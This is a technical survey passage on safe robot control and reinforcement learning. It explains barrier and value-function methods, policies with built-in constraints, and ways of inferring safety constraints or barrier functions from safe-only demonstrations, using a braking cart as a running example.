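Unlike an ordinary safety value function, V involves no search over policies, so following one trajectory is enough.

The trajectory has no end, but checking a finite part of it is enough under three assumptions: the policy converges to a single target, we can calculate a time after which the trajectory stays within a small distance of the target, and there are no failures within that distance. For example, if a robot's distance from its target shrinks as e^(−t), a trajectory that starts 1 m away comes within 1 cm after 4.6 seconds, so only those 4.6 seconds need checking.

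Vats and colleagues prove that the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set that the uncorrected policy never leaves. This set is generally smaller than the largest safe set. For example, a robot heading straight for an obstacle 2 m away has a negative V, although a small detour would keep it safe. To allow for such detours, the method combines a barrier condition on h, which keeps the robot out of the obstacle, with one on V, which steers it towards states from which the policy can finish safely.

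This combination also addresses the deadlock in which a barrier filter cancels all of a robot's motion. At the surface of the obstacle V is negative, so the second condition requires V to rise. Standing still would not raise V, and the first condition forbids moving inwards, so the robot moves along the surface. In a simulation with a star-shaped obstacle, every tested trajectory reached the goal, while some got stuck with an ordinary barrier. Where the left and right detours are equally good, Vats and colleagues pick a side. The correction is discontinuous at those points, so the barrier theorem's continuity condition does not hold there.

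On a real Franka arm, neither the method nor an ordinary distance barrier led to a collision in three tasks: pouring, putting a bottle on a shelf and laying down a plate. The method began correcting 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the closest approach, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the distance barrier, and its commanded motion was smoother. The arm also avoided a sphere that a person moved into its path, although the proof covers only fixed obstacles. When f is a neural differential equation, a second network has to approximate V, so the certificate is only as accurate as that network.

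### When the robot cannot follow the velocity

All these proofs concern the velocity that the policy commands, which a real arm may not match because it has mass and its motors have limited force. In *Learning Complex Motion Plans using Neural ODEs with Safety and Stability Guarantees*, Nawaz, Li and colleagues (2023) correct a learned velocity field up to 1,000 times a second and send the result to a separate controller that sets the joint torques. They note that the commanded velocity may differ from the robot's real velocity.

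A velocity policy with κ = 2 would limit the cart's speed to 2(10 − p). A cart driving at 4 m/s reaches this limit at p = 8. To stay under it, the cart would have to slow down at κv = 8 m/s², but its brakes can slow it at only 2 m/s². Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s.

With κ = 0.5, the cart never needs to brake harder than 2 m/s², so it can follow the command exactly. But the limit then starts to slow a cart moving at 4 m/s at p = 2, when it could safely wait until p = 6 to brake. A velocity policy can therefore be safe for a machine with inertia, but the designer has to know the machine's limits and may give up a lot of space.

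Saveriano and Lee avoid part of the problem by planning the trajectory without feedback from the robot and having a stiff controller track it. They state that their guarantee does not directly apply if the policy uses the measured position, because the correction ignores the robot's dynamics. Vats and colleagues use the measured position and enlarge the obstacle by a buffer.

Whether an action is safe can also depend on the state of the low-level controller. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to handle strict limits on contact force and velocity. At each control step, the method calculates the permitted actions from the controller's current state and moves the proposed action to the nearest permitted one.

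### Sampling only safe actions

Most reinforcement learning policies output an action, such as a force, and do not determine the velocity directly. During training they usually choose it at random from a distribution. Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, restrict that distribution to safe actions. If C(s) is the set of actions that keep the next state in the safe set, the new policy is

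π_C(a | s) = π(a | s) / π(C(s) | s) for actions in C(s), and 0 for all others

The denominator is the probability that the original policy chooses a safe action. A shield rescales the grid cart's probabilities in the same way. The simplest way to sample from the new policy is to keep drawing actions from the original one until one is safe.

The learning algorithm also has to account for the denominator. If only 5 per cent of the original policy's probability falls on safe actions, each safe action becomes 20 times as likely. This factor changes as the policy learns, so Suttle and colleagues include its derivative in the training update.

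The training algorithm provably converges to policies where no small change in the parameters would improve the reward to first order, though these may not be the best policies overall. Every action is safe throughout training, but the proof assumes that C(s) is known exactly in every state, that it is never smaller than some fixed size, and that the agent can reach every part of the safe set from every safe state.

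The cart's largest safe set fails the size condition because only full braking is safe at its boundary, so C(s) contains a single action there. With the smaller safe set for brakes of 1.5 m/s², the policy could choose any acceleration between −2 and −1.5 m/s² at the boundary.

In their experiments, Suttle and colleagues use a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1, and stretch it to fit the safe actions. For the cart at p = 5 and v = 4, the barrier function with κ = 1 allows accelerations from −2 to −1.5 m/s², so a sample of 0.6 becomes −2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = −1.7 m/s². With several action variables, the method needs a box that fits inside the safe set, so it excludes safe actions outside the box.

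In the experiments, a simulated quadcopter had to fly around an obstacle to reach a goal. With the Beta policy, it stayed safe and learned to reach the goal. A policy behind an external barrier filter also stayed safe but failed to reach the goal when the obstacle was directly in the way. These experiments used PPO, a popular training algorithm that the convergence proof does not cover.

### Making the policy affine near the limit

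Suttle and colleagues' method requires knowing which actions are safe. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) needs only a simulator or robot to sample from and a bound on how nonlinear its dynamics are. The method places a buffer in front of the limit and trains the policy to push the state back wherever it enters the buffer.

Normally, someone would have to check this at every point of the buffer, because a network could push back at both ends and still drive the state forwards in the middle. Bouvier and colleagues rule this out by making the policy affine inside the buffer, so its output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. They use POLICE, an algorithm by Balestriero and LeCun. A network with common activation functions such as ReLU is made up of affine pieces, which meet where a unit switches on or off. POLICE adjusts the network's biases so that no unit switches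 inside the buffer.

The dynamics may still be nonlinear. Let ε be the largest difference, anywhere in the buffer, between the real velocity towards the limit and an affine approximation of it. The theorem requires a velocity of at most −2ε at every corner of the buffer. Its proof has three steps:

1. At each corner, the approximate velocity is at most −2ε + ε = −ε.
2. Inside the buffer, the approximate velocity is a weighted average of its values at the corners, so it is also at most −ε.
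3. The real velocity differs from the approximate one by at most ε, so it is never positive.

For the limit x ≤ 1, suppose the buffer runs from x = 0.9 to x = 1 and ε is 0.05. Velocities of −0.1 at x = 0.9 and −0.3 at x = 1 pass the test. The state then cannot cross the buffer, but it also cannot use most of it. The cap of 2(1 − x) instead lets the state approach the limit gradually.

With discrete time steps, the buffer must be wide enough that the state cannot jump over it in one step. At a top speed of 0.8, the buffer must be at least 0.08 wide for steps of 0.1 and 0.48 wide for steps of 0.6. The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics and an ε that is not too small. Bouvier and colleagues estimate ε from samples, so they recommend overestimating it.

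POLICE makes the policy affine, but training has to make it push in the right direction, so the guarantee holds only once the policy passes the test at every corner. In a simulated pendulum task, the agent alternated between ordinary training and practice at the corners, with a penalty whenever it failed the test. The affine policy passed after 1,180 episodes, while an ordinary network with the same training and penalties never met the condition everywhere in the buffer.

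This version works only if the action affects the constrained quantity's velocity directly, which rules out the cart's position. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, extend it to systems with inertia. They let the state enter the buffer at some speed but require that speed to fall as the limit gets closer. For the cart, the buffer could consist of the states with

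p ≥ 2 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 0.5(10 − p)

The region is a triangle whose corners are standing still at 2 m, standing still at the wall, and driving at 4 m/s at 2 m. At each corner, the acceleration must be at most −0.5v − 2ε. The cart's dynamics are affine, so ε is zero, and the policy a = −0.5v meets this limit at all three corners.

The buffer is as long as the one for the velocity policy with κ = 0.5, because both replace the curved boundary of the cart's safe set with a straight line. If nonlinear brakes raised ε to 0.1, the corner at 4 m/s would require 2.2 m/s² of braking, and the designer would have to start the buffer at about 1.1 m for 2 m/s² to be enough.

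The theorem applies only to trajectories that enter the buffer below its speed limit and whose other variables stay within the buffer's range. In the pendulum simulation, a pole that reached 0.1 radians at less than 1 radian per second stayed below 0.2 radians, while some trajectories under an ordinary policy exceeded that limit. In a simulated space shuttle landing, the constrained policy touched down gently and the ordinary one crashed.

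### Blending with a safe controller

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, start with a controller that is already known to be safe. Their policy, AutoSafe, outputs a weighted average of the learned action and the safe one:

a = (1 − λ)a_learned + λa_safe

The weight λ depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at the boundary where the safe controller must take over:

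λ = (e^(k(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^k − 1)

λ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the margin disappears. The network learns the sharpness k, which determines how early λ rises. At half the full margin, λ is 0.38 for k = 1 but only 0.08 for k = 5. Random exploration shrinks as λ rises, because the learned action's noise is also multiplied by 1 − λ.

The average of a safe and an unsafe action can still be unsafe. At p = 5 and v = 4, averaging the cart's proposed +1 m/s² equally with full braking gives −0.5 m/s², but the barrier condition with κ = 1 requires −1.5 m/s². If the learned policy steers left around an obstacle and the safe controller steers right, their average may lead straight into it. AutoSafe therefore sets λ to 1 whenever the margin reaches zero, and its safety guarantee comes from this hard switch.

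Cao and colleagues also derive the smallest λ that keeps the probability of an unsafe action below a chosen level, assuming that the safety margin changes linearly between the two actions. They use this result to motivate their formula for λ, but the formula itself does not guarantee that the probability stays below that level.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks with five training runs each. The table compares AutoSafe with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with a filter that switches abruptly to the same kind of safe controller. Each cell gives the average reward and average number of violations.

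| Task | SAC without a filter | Abrupt switching | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 479; 74 | 385; 0 | 478; 0 |
| Controlling blood glucose | −155; 24 | −124; 0 | −131; 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 0.6; 2,437 | 18; 50 | 741; 0 |
| Navigating with a four-legged robot | 602; 1,896 | 1,881; 0.2 | 2,015; 0 |

AutoSafe had no violations on any task. Its clearest advantage was on the quadrotor, where abrupt switching almost prevented learning. On the four-legged robot, the two methods' rewards varied too much between runs to show a clear difference. Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole system. They designed the safe controller with a linear model of the dynamics, and they warn that an inaccurate model can limit performance.

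### Built-in constraints compared with external filters

Building the constraint into the policy mainly helps with training, because the learning algorithm can account for how its choices affect the action the machine carries out. A filter that replaces actions abruptly hides this connection, because many different proposals lead to the same safe action. However, an external filter can protect a finished policy without further training. POLICEd RL, by contrast, needs extra training at the corners of its buffer, and Bouvier and colleagues note that this often conflicts with learning the task.

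If the cart's wall moves from 10 m to 9 m, an engineer can update an external filter, the velocity cap, or Suttle and colleagues' restricted distribution by changing one number. The policy is then safe immediately, although it may need retraining to perform well. With POLICEd RL, the buffer moves too, and the policy has to train until the new corners pass the test. The original POLICE algorithm also handles only one convex region. *mPOLICE* (2025) removes this limit by giving each region its own pattern of active units.

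Of these methods, only POLICEd RL requires checking the trained network itself. The check is simple for small systems but grows quickly with the number of state variables, because a box-shaped buffer has 2ⁿ corners for n variables. That is 16 for the pendulum and more than a million for a system with 20 variables. After the check, the policy runs as an ordinary network with no extra computation.

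With the other methods, the safety argument holds for any network weights. Instead of the weights, engineers have to check the velocity cap, the set of safe actions or the safe controller. An external filter needs the same kind of component, and errors in it are just as dangerous when it is built into the policy. If the set of safe actions is computed from an overestimate of the cart's braking force, the cart can hit the wall even though the policy samples only actions from that set.

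## What do safe-only demonstrations reveal about the constraint?

The cart's constraint fits on one line, but many constraints are hard to write down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or cleaning the dishes. A human helper would know this without being told. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer such an unstated constraint from demonstrations that obey it. These safe-only demonstrations contain no labelled failures, unlike the recordings of spilled candy.

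Suppose a recorded cart never goes beyond 8 m. There may be a wall at 8 m, the power supply may end there so the cart cannot go further, or the cart may deliver parcels to a desk there and have no reason to continue. A state missing from the data can therefore be forbidden, unreachable or merely unattractive, and the recorded positions and speeds are the same in all three cases.

When a demonstrator avoids a state, this suggests a constraint if we know that it could have reached the state and would have earned more reward by doing so. For example, if a cart's motor works beyond 8 m and the cart earns more reward the further it goes, stopping at 8 m is evidence of a constraint. If the reward is unknown, many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), algorithms in this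 field therefore generally assume a known reward and look for the smallest constraint that explains the data.

### Better routes that nobody took

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. They assume that the designer knows the dynamics, the limits on the actions and the cost function the demonstrator minimizes. If the demonstrator is optimal, any lower-cost trajectory for the same task must break the unknown constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. The algorithm generates many such trajectories by random sampling.

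A trajectory with a higher reward than the demonstration must contain at least one forbidden state, but it doesn't show which one. Suppose the cart's reward rises the further it gets, and the demonstrator stops at 10 m. A trajectory that ends at 12 m would earn more, so there must be a forbidden position between 10 and 12 m. A trajectory that ends at 10.1 m narrows this range to 10 cm. Chou and colleagues get similarly precise information by changing only a short piece of a demonstration at a time.

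The algorithm then divides the space into cells and marks each one as safe or forbidden. Every cell that a demonstration passes through must be safe, and every trajectory with a better objective value than the demonstration must pass through at least one forbidden cell. An integer program searches for markings that meet these conditions.

In one example, a robot takes the shortest path around a U-shaped forbidden region on a 5 × 5 grid. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets. The table shows how many remain after each demonstration.

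| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations alone | Sets that also explain the cheaper trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in two cells. No further demonstration could show which set is right, because no task has a shorter path that passes through only one of those cells.

The algorithm finds the cells that are certainly forbidden by marking each cell as safe in turn and checking whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell is forbidden in every explanation of the data. Under some conditions on the grid and the time steps, all these cells lie inside the true forbidden region. In discrete time, however, they can only form an outer shell, no thicker than the distance the system can move in one step. Any trajectory that goes deeper also passes through the shell, so the shell is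 enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided that trajectory. The shell can have gaps, for example along the straight edges of an obstacle, so a robot that avoided only these cells could still enter the forbidden region.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, point out that infinitely many constraints often explain the same demonstration. A robot that avoids everything that might be forbidden may have no route left. Their planner assigns probabilities to the possible constraints, allows a limited risk of violation, and updates the probabilities as the robot discovers more.

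Newer work drops the assumption of known dynamics. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, train a network on the demonstrations to predict the next state. They then randomly change short stretches of the demonstrated actions and predict the results. If a changed stretch is predicted to earn more reward than the original, including the reward expected afterwards, they train a second network to classify it as a violation. They prove that this classification is correct if the predictions are exact and the demonstrator is optimal.

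In four simulated mazes, the learned and true forbidden regions had an average overlap of 0.71 (shared area divided by combined area). An earlier method reached 0.43, although it also received data that could include violations. Robots that planned with the new method's maps broke the constraint in 4 to 9 per cent of time steps, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for the earlier method. Robots that planned with the true map broke it in 0 to 6 per cent of time steps because they sometimes cut corners.

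Errors in the learned dynamics can also lead the method to infer constraints that don't exist. If the network predicts that the cart can accelerate at 3 m/s² when its limit is 2 m/s², the demonstrator appears to have avoided a faster, better start on purpose. The method would then forbid that start, even though the demonstrator didn't use it only because the cart couldn't accelerate that quickly.

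### The most likely constraint

The methods so far assume that any route with a higher reward than the demonstrated one must violate the constraint, which is too strong if demonstrators sometimes make poor choices. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward, so demonstrators usually choose good trajectories but not always the best one. Forbidding a state removes all trajectories through it and makes the remaining ones more likely. The best constraint removes as much probability as possible without removing any demonstration.

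Suppose three routes lead to a goal, and without constraints a demonstrator would take A with probability 0.68, B with probability 0.30 and the long detour C with probability 0.02. All ten demonstrators take B. If every route were allowed, the chance of this would be about six in a million. If A is forbidden, B's probability rises to 0.30/0.32, or about 0.94, and the chance that all ten take B is 52 per cent. Demonstrators would rarely take C even if it were allowed, so its absence is weak evidence that C is forbidden.

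Forbidding C as well would raise the chance to 100 per cent. Likelihood alone therefore favors forbidding everything that the demonstrations don't contain. To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one constraint at a time, starting with the most useful. It stops when the next constraint would reduce the KL divergence between observed and predicted behavior by less than a threshold. In the example, forbidding A reduces the divergence by 1.14, and forbidding C as well reduces it by only another 0.06. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main examples, the algorithm forbids A and allows C.

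One test of the method used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space with no obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and unnecessarily forbade three others. A lower threshold could have found more of the obstacle, but with more false constraints.

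The algorithm also accounts for demonstrators looking ahead. It prunes dead ends as a shield's algorithm does, so for the grid cart, a constraint on crashes alone can explain why no demonstrator ever arrives at distance 0 with speed 2.

### Demonstrations of several tasks

Kim and colleagues treat the problem as a game that works with neural networks and continuous states. One player trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The other picks the constraint c that best separates this policy π from the expert's policy π_E, by maximizing

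J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

where J is the expected total over a run. The constraint player therefore forbids rewarding behavior that the expert avoided, and the policy player has to find another way to earn reward.

If the true constraint is among those the second player can choose, the game produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. The policy's expected cost under the true constraint exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks to zero as the game continues. The guarantee is on expected cost, as in a CMDP, and applies only to the demonstrated task.

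A constraint learned from demonstrations of a single task tends to be much too strict. Training usually rewards the learner for acting somewhat randomly, so it occasionally visits every state it can reach. The constraint player can then distinguish the learner from the expert by forbidding every state the expert did not visit. For example, a robot trained only on demonstrations of people making toast might learn a constraint against ever opening the fridge.

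A constraint inferred from demonstrations of one task may forbid safe actions that the task didn't require. Demonstrations of other tasks correct this, provided that all tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. For example, a demonstration of fetching milk shows that opening the fridge is allowed. Kim and colleagues therefore learn a single constraint through a game against a separate policy for each task.

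One test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but doing so incurred a cost. The method recovered approximately the whole maze from demonstrations of ten tasks, but with demonstrations of only one task, it learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the others. Training ten separate networks and averaging their outputs also failed.

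Recovering the constraint completely takes far more data. For finitely many states and actions, the proof requires one expert policy for every combination of state and action, so 100 states with four actions each would need 400 policies. These policies must all be optimal and distinct, and the constraint must reduce the reward each one earns. Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding for realistic problems. They prove that with enough randomly drawn tasks, the learned constraint works well on average for new tasks from the same source.

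### Mixing policies that are known to be safe

All these methods require knowing the demonstrators' rewards. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works without this knowledge. It describes each policy by its feature totals f(π), such as the expected, discounted number of crashes or time spent speeding, and assumes that the cost is linear in these features, J(π) = w·f(π), with unknown weights w and an unknown limit ξ.

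Suppose two demonstrators' policies π₁ and π₂ meet the limit, and the feature totals of a third policy π are a weighted average of theirs, with weights λ and 1 − λ. Then

J(π) = λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂) ≤ ξ

so π meets the limit too. This is true for every w and ξ that fit the demonstrations, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer them. For a new task, it looks for the best policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators'. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

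The simplest such policy picks one demonstrator at random before the run and copies that demonstrator until the end. Averaging the trajectories instead can fail, just as averaging two actions can. Suppose one demonstrator passes 1 m to the left of an obstacle's center and the other passes 1 m to the right. A robot that copies either one misses the obstacle, but a robot that steers for the average of their positions hits it.

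Whether the theorem rules out this crash depends on the choice of features. If one feature is the time spent inside the obstacle, it is zero for both demonstrators, so it must be zero for every policy the algorithm accepts. Since time cannot be negative, such a policy enters the obstacle with probability zero. If the only feature is instead the average sideways position while passing the obstacle, the demonstrators have values of −1 and 1. A policy that drives through the middle has a value of 0, halfway between them, so the algorithm would accept it. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because no linear function of the sideways position can be within the limit at −1 and 1 but above it at 0.

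In a driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues' method learned from demonstrations of left and right turns at an intersection and then drove straight across. It stayed safe even when the other drivers were more aggressive than in the demonstrations, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the method found no policy in the safe set, the car stopped before the intersection. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to combinations of earlier behavior may perform very badly on new tasks.

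### Why ideal inference recovers the backward reachable tube

An expert who avoids the wall also avoids states from which a crash is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues examine what this means for the learned constraint. They start with a lemma that the same policies are optimal for two experts with the same goal and dynamics, if one has to avoid the failure set F and the other has to avoid the whole backward reachable tube (the states from which entering F is unavoidable).

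A policy that never fails can't enter the tube, because every path from there leads to failure. A policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of F, because F is part of the tube. The two experts therefore choose from the same policies, and with the same goal they make the same choice. For the cart, demonstrations under the rule p ≤ 10 are identical to demonstrations under the rule p + v²/4 ≤ 10 for forward motion, so no amount of such data can show which rule the expert followed.

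This also explains why the cells that Chou and colleagues' method identifies as certainly unsafe stay inside the failure set. Forbidding only the failure set is enough to explain the demonstrations, so no state outside it is forbidden in every explanation. Kim and colleagues' game instead selects the constraint that best separates the learner from the expert, which favors a larger set.

Qadri and colleagues analyse the first round of that game, using a classifier to separate the two policies. The learner has no constraint yet, and its reward includes a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state with some positive frequency ρ_L(s). The expert receives the same bonus and visits states with frequency ρ_E(s). The best possible classifier gives each state the score

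c(s) = log(ρ_L(s)/ρ_E(s))

If the learner visits a state in 2 per cent of time steps and the expert in 4 per cent, the score is log 0.5, or about −0.7. If the expert never visits the state, the score is infinite. The expert never enters the backward reachable tube, so every state in the tube has an infinite score. The proof assumes that the randomness takes the expert to every state outside the tube, so only states in the tube have infinite scores.

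This is convenient if the robot has the same dynamics as the demonstrator, because the learned set already accounts for the braking distance. Nobody had to write down the equations of motion or the location of the wall.

### What happens to safe states that no demonstration reaches?

The result depends on the assumption that the expert visits every safe state. Suppose the cart's wall is 0.5 m thick and has an empty hall behind it. A cart standing still at 12 m is safe, but an expert that starts in front of the wall can't get there without crashing. The learner has no constraint in the first round, so it drives through the wall into the hall. Because only the learner visits the hall, the classifier gives the whole hall an infinite score, even though the hall is not in the tube.

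A cautious demonstrator causes the same kind of error. If the cart's brakes deliver 2 m/s² but the driver never plans to use more than 1 m/s², the driver stays at least 8 m from the wall when moving at 4 m/s. The classifier then marks all closer positions at that speed as unsafe, and the data look as if they came from a cart with weak brakes. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) train a barrier function on inferred labels. They note that the learned unsafe set becomes too large if the expert avoids safe states that the learner would visit.

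Some states appear in neither the expert's data nor the learner's. If every run starts at rest at p = 0, a cart that accelerates at 2 m/s² needs 4 m to reach 4 m/s, so neither the expert nor the learner can be moving at that speed at p = 1. The score there is the logarithm of 0/0, which is undefined, and a neural network will extrapolate a value from nearby states.

Using several tasks makes the assumption more realistic because the expert's visits add up across tasks, but it can correct the error in the hall only if some demonstration starts there. Rarely visited safe states also remain a problem, because a real network can't output infinity. Qadri and colleagues limit its output to between −1 and 1 and display scores above 0.6 as unsafe, so a safe state that experts seldom visit can be shown as unsafe.

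### An experiment with two cars

Qadri and colleagues tested their result with a simulated Dubins car, a simple model whose state is two position coordinates and a heading. The car had to drive between various starting points and goals without entering a circle of radius 1. Its normal speed was 0.6, and a disturbance could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis.

An agile version of the car could change its forward speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For a less agile version, both limits were 0.7. The agile car could therefore reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal push of about 0.85. The less agile car could reverse at only 0.1, so it had to turn away from the obstacle early.

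For each car, Qadri and colleagues trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations. They then ran the multi-task game with three random seeds and compared the learned constraints with tubes that a numerical solver computed on a 200 × 200 × 200 grid of states. The learned constraints resembled these tubes and, like them, were larger for the less agile car. They attribute the remaining errors to regions with few demonstrations. They could not easily add more tasks because each task requires a full reinforcement learning run in every round of the game.

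The agile car's tube was close to the circle. Earlier experiments often used agile systems, and Qadri and colleagues suggest that this is why the difference between the failure set and the tube had gone unnoticed. Their own experiment supports the theory, but only for a system with three state variables and one obstacle, and with experts trained to behave randomly enough to satisfy the theorem.

### Moving the constraint to a cart with different brakes

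A tube depends on the dynamics, so a constraint learned from one machine may be wrong for another. Suppose the demonstrations come from a cart that brakes at 1 m/s² and needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s, while the new cart brakes at 2 m/s² and needs only 4 m. The new cart would lose 4 m of usable track, just as it would if its model underestimated its brakes. Some tasks would become impossible under the learned constraint. For example, the new cart can stop safely from p = 4 at 4 m/s, but the constraint forbids this state, so no policy that starts there can satisfy it.

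If instead the demonstrations come from a cart that can brake at 2 m/s² and the new cart can brake at only 1 m/s², the learned set allows 4 m/s up to p = 6. A filter that only checks whether the next state is in the learned set would let the new cart drive at full speed up to that point. From there, the cart would crash at about 2.8 m/s even with full braking.

The new cart can still use the learned constraint if it plans ahead with its own dynamics and checks that its whole braking manoeuvre stays out of the learned set. The manoeuvre ends at rest, and at zero speed the learned set begins at p = 10, just like the failure set. Planning this way therefore gives the correct point at which the cart must start braking, p = 2.

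Moving a constraint from a moderately agile machine to a less agile one does not make the policy too cautious if the tube is exact and the planner looks far enough ahead. Qadri and colleagues state that it does, but this result follows from their own assumptions. They assume that the less agile machine's tube contains the more agile machine's tube, which is the learned one. A policy that keeps the less agile machine safe never enters that machine's tube, so it never enters the learned tube either, and the learned constraint rules out no safe policy. The constraint causes extra caution only when the new machine is more agile than the old one.

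Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. For carts with brakes of 1, 2 and 4 m/s², the learned distances at 4 m/s are 8, 4 and 2 m. The shared states are the tube of the cart with the best brakes, so the other two carts add nothing. The proposal is more useful when machines have different strengths. If one car brakes well and another turns well, the set of states from which neither can avoid failure can be smaller than either car's tube.

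Research on learning rewards uses the same idea. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that an inferred reward can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Its method chooses which dynamics the expert should demonstrate next, so it needs fewer demonstrations.

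A designer can also restrict what the constraint may depend on. Kim and colleagues allowed only a linear function of the robot's position or velocity in some of their single-task experiments, and the learned constraint converged to the true one. If the cart's constraint may depend only on position, p + v²/4 ≤ 10 is ruled out. Demonstrators who stop right at the wall then reveal the limit of 10 m, and the controller of any new cart can compute that cart's braking distance from there. But the designer must know that only position matters. If the demonstrators were also obeying a speed limit near the wall, a constraint on position alone could not represent it.

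## How can safe-only demonstrations shape a policy?

Inverse constraint learning turns demonstrations into a constraint, which a policy or filter then has to enforce. Demonstrations can also shape the policy directly. The simplest way is behavior cloning, which trains a network to output the demonstrator's action in every recorded state. It needs no reward, dynamics or constraint, and a perfect copy would be as safe as the demonstrator.

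A network copies demonstrations imperfectly, and its small errors lead to states that no demonstration covers. Suppose every demonstrator drives the cart at 4 m/s, then brakes at 1 m/s² from p = 2 and stops at the wall. A cloned policy that starts braking half a metre late is still moving at 4 m/s at p = 2.5, where every demonstrator was already slower. If it then brakes at 1 m/s², as the demonstrators did, it hits the wall at 1 m/s. Braking at 1.07 m/s² would prevent the crash, but no demonstration contains that correction.

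Without examples of recovery, the harm from leaving the demonstrated states grows faster than the length of the run. Suppose a policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving those states at each step. If it could return immediately, it would spend an average of about 0.1 steps out of 100 in unfamiliar states. If it never returns, the average is about 5 steps out of 100, or 19 out of 200.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, point out that demonstrations rarely show a robot close to an obstacle, so a cloned policy learns little about getting away from one. When their cloned policy steered a simulated robot equipped with a laser scanner, the robot collided in 5 per cent of runs in the room where the training data came from and in 31 per cent in the harder of two new rooms.

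One remedy is DAgger, in which an expert gives the right action for states that the learned policy reaches. This covers states missing from the demonstrations, but it requires an expert on call, and the policy must first make the mistakes that the expert corrects. If a safety filter will run alongside the policy, demonstrations can also prepare the policy for the filter's corrections. Other methods need nothing more from the demonstrators and either keep the system close to the recorded states or train it to return to them.

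### Learning a barrier from demonstrated states

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn a barrier function h from pairs of states and expert actions. They assume that the dynamics are known. They draw a small ball around every demonstrated state, and the balls together form the demonstrated region. Around this region they add a thin layer and fill it with sample points, which need no expert actions. The function h must then meet three conditions:

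1. At the demonstrated states, h is at least some positive margin.
2. At the sample points in the layer, h is below zero by at least some margin.
3. At each demonstrated state sᵢ, the expert's own action aᵢ satisfies the barrier inequality with a margin to spare.

Written out, the third condition is

∇h(sᵢ)·(f(sᵢ) + g(sᵢ)aᵢ) + α(h(sᵢ)) ≥ margin

The inequality needs only one suitable action in each state. The expert's action can play this role, so nobody has to search for one.

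This makes the result depend on how the expert behaved. For the cart at p = 5 and v = 4, the function h = 10 − p − v²/4 equals 1. With κ = 1, h may fall by at most 1 per second. If the expert brakes at 1.6 m/s², h falls by 0.8 per second, which satisfies the inequality. If the expert brakes at 1.4 m/s², h falls by 1.2 per second, and the method rejects h even though it is a valid barrier function and slightly harder braking would have satisfied the inequality. Robey and colleagues therefore advise that demonstrations show how to move away from danger.

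The states in the layer may be safe. The second condition makes h negative there only so that the boundary h = 0 lies inside the demonstrated region. If no demonstrator drives past 8 m, the learned barrier will keep the cart from going much further, even if they stopped there for reasons other than safety.

### From sample points to every state

The three conditions cover only finitely many points, but the system also passes through the states in between. Robey and colleagues close this gap with Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a function changes. If a quantity is at least m at a sample point and changes by at most L per unit of distance, then at distance ε it is at least m − Lε. It therefore stays non-negative as long as

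L ≤ m/ε

Their first example has two state variables, and the system is safe while both are at most 1. The table gives the margins and the sample spacing, which is the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest sample.

| Condition | Margin | Sample spacing | Largest permitted L |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is positive on demonstrated states | 0.1 | 0.0167 | 6 |
| h is negative in the layer | 0.3 | 0.0333 | 9 |
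| The expert's action satisfies the inequality | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.6 |

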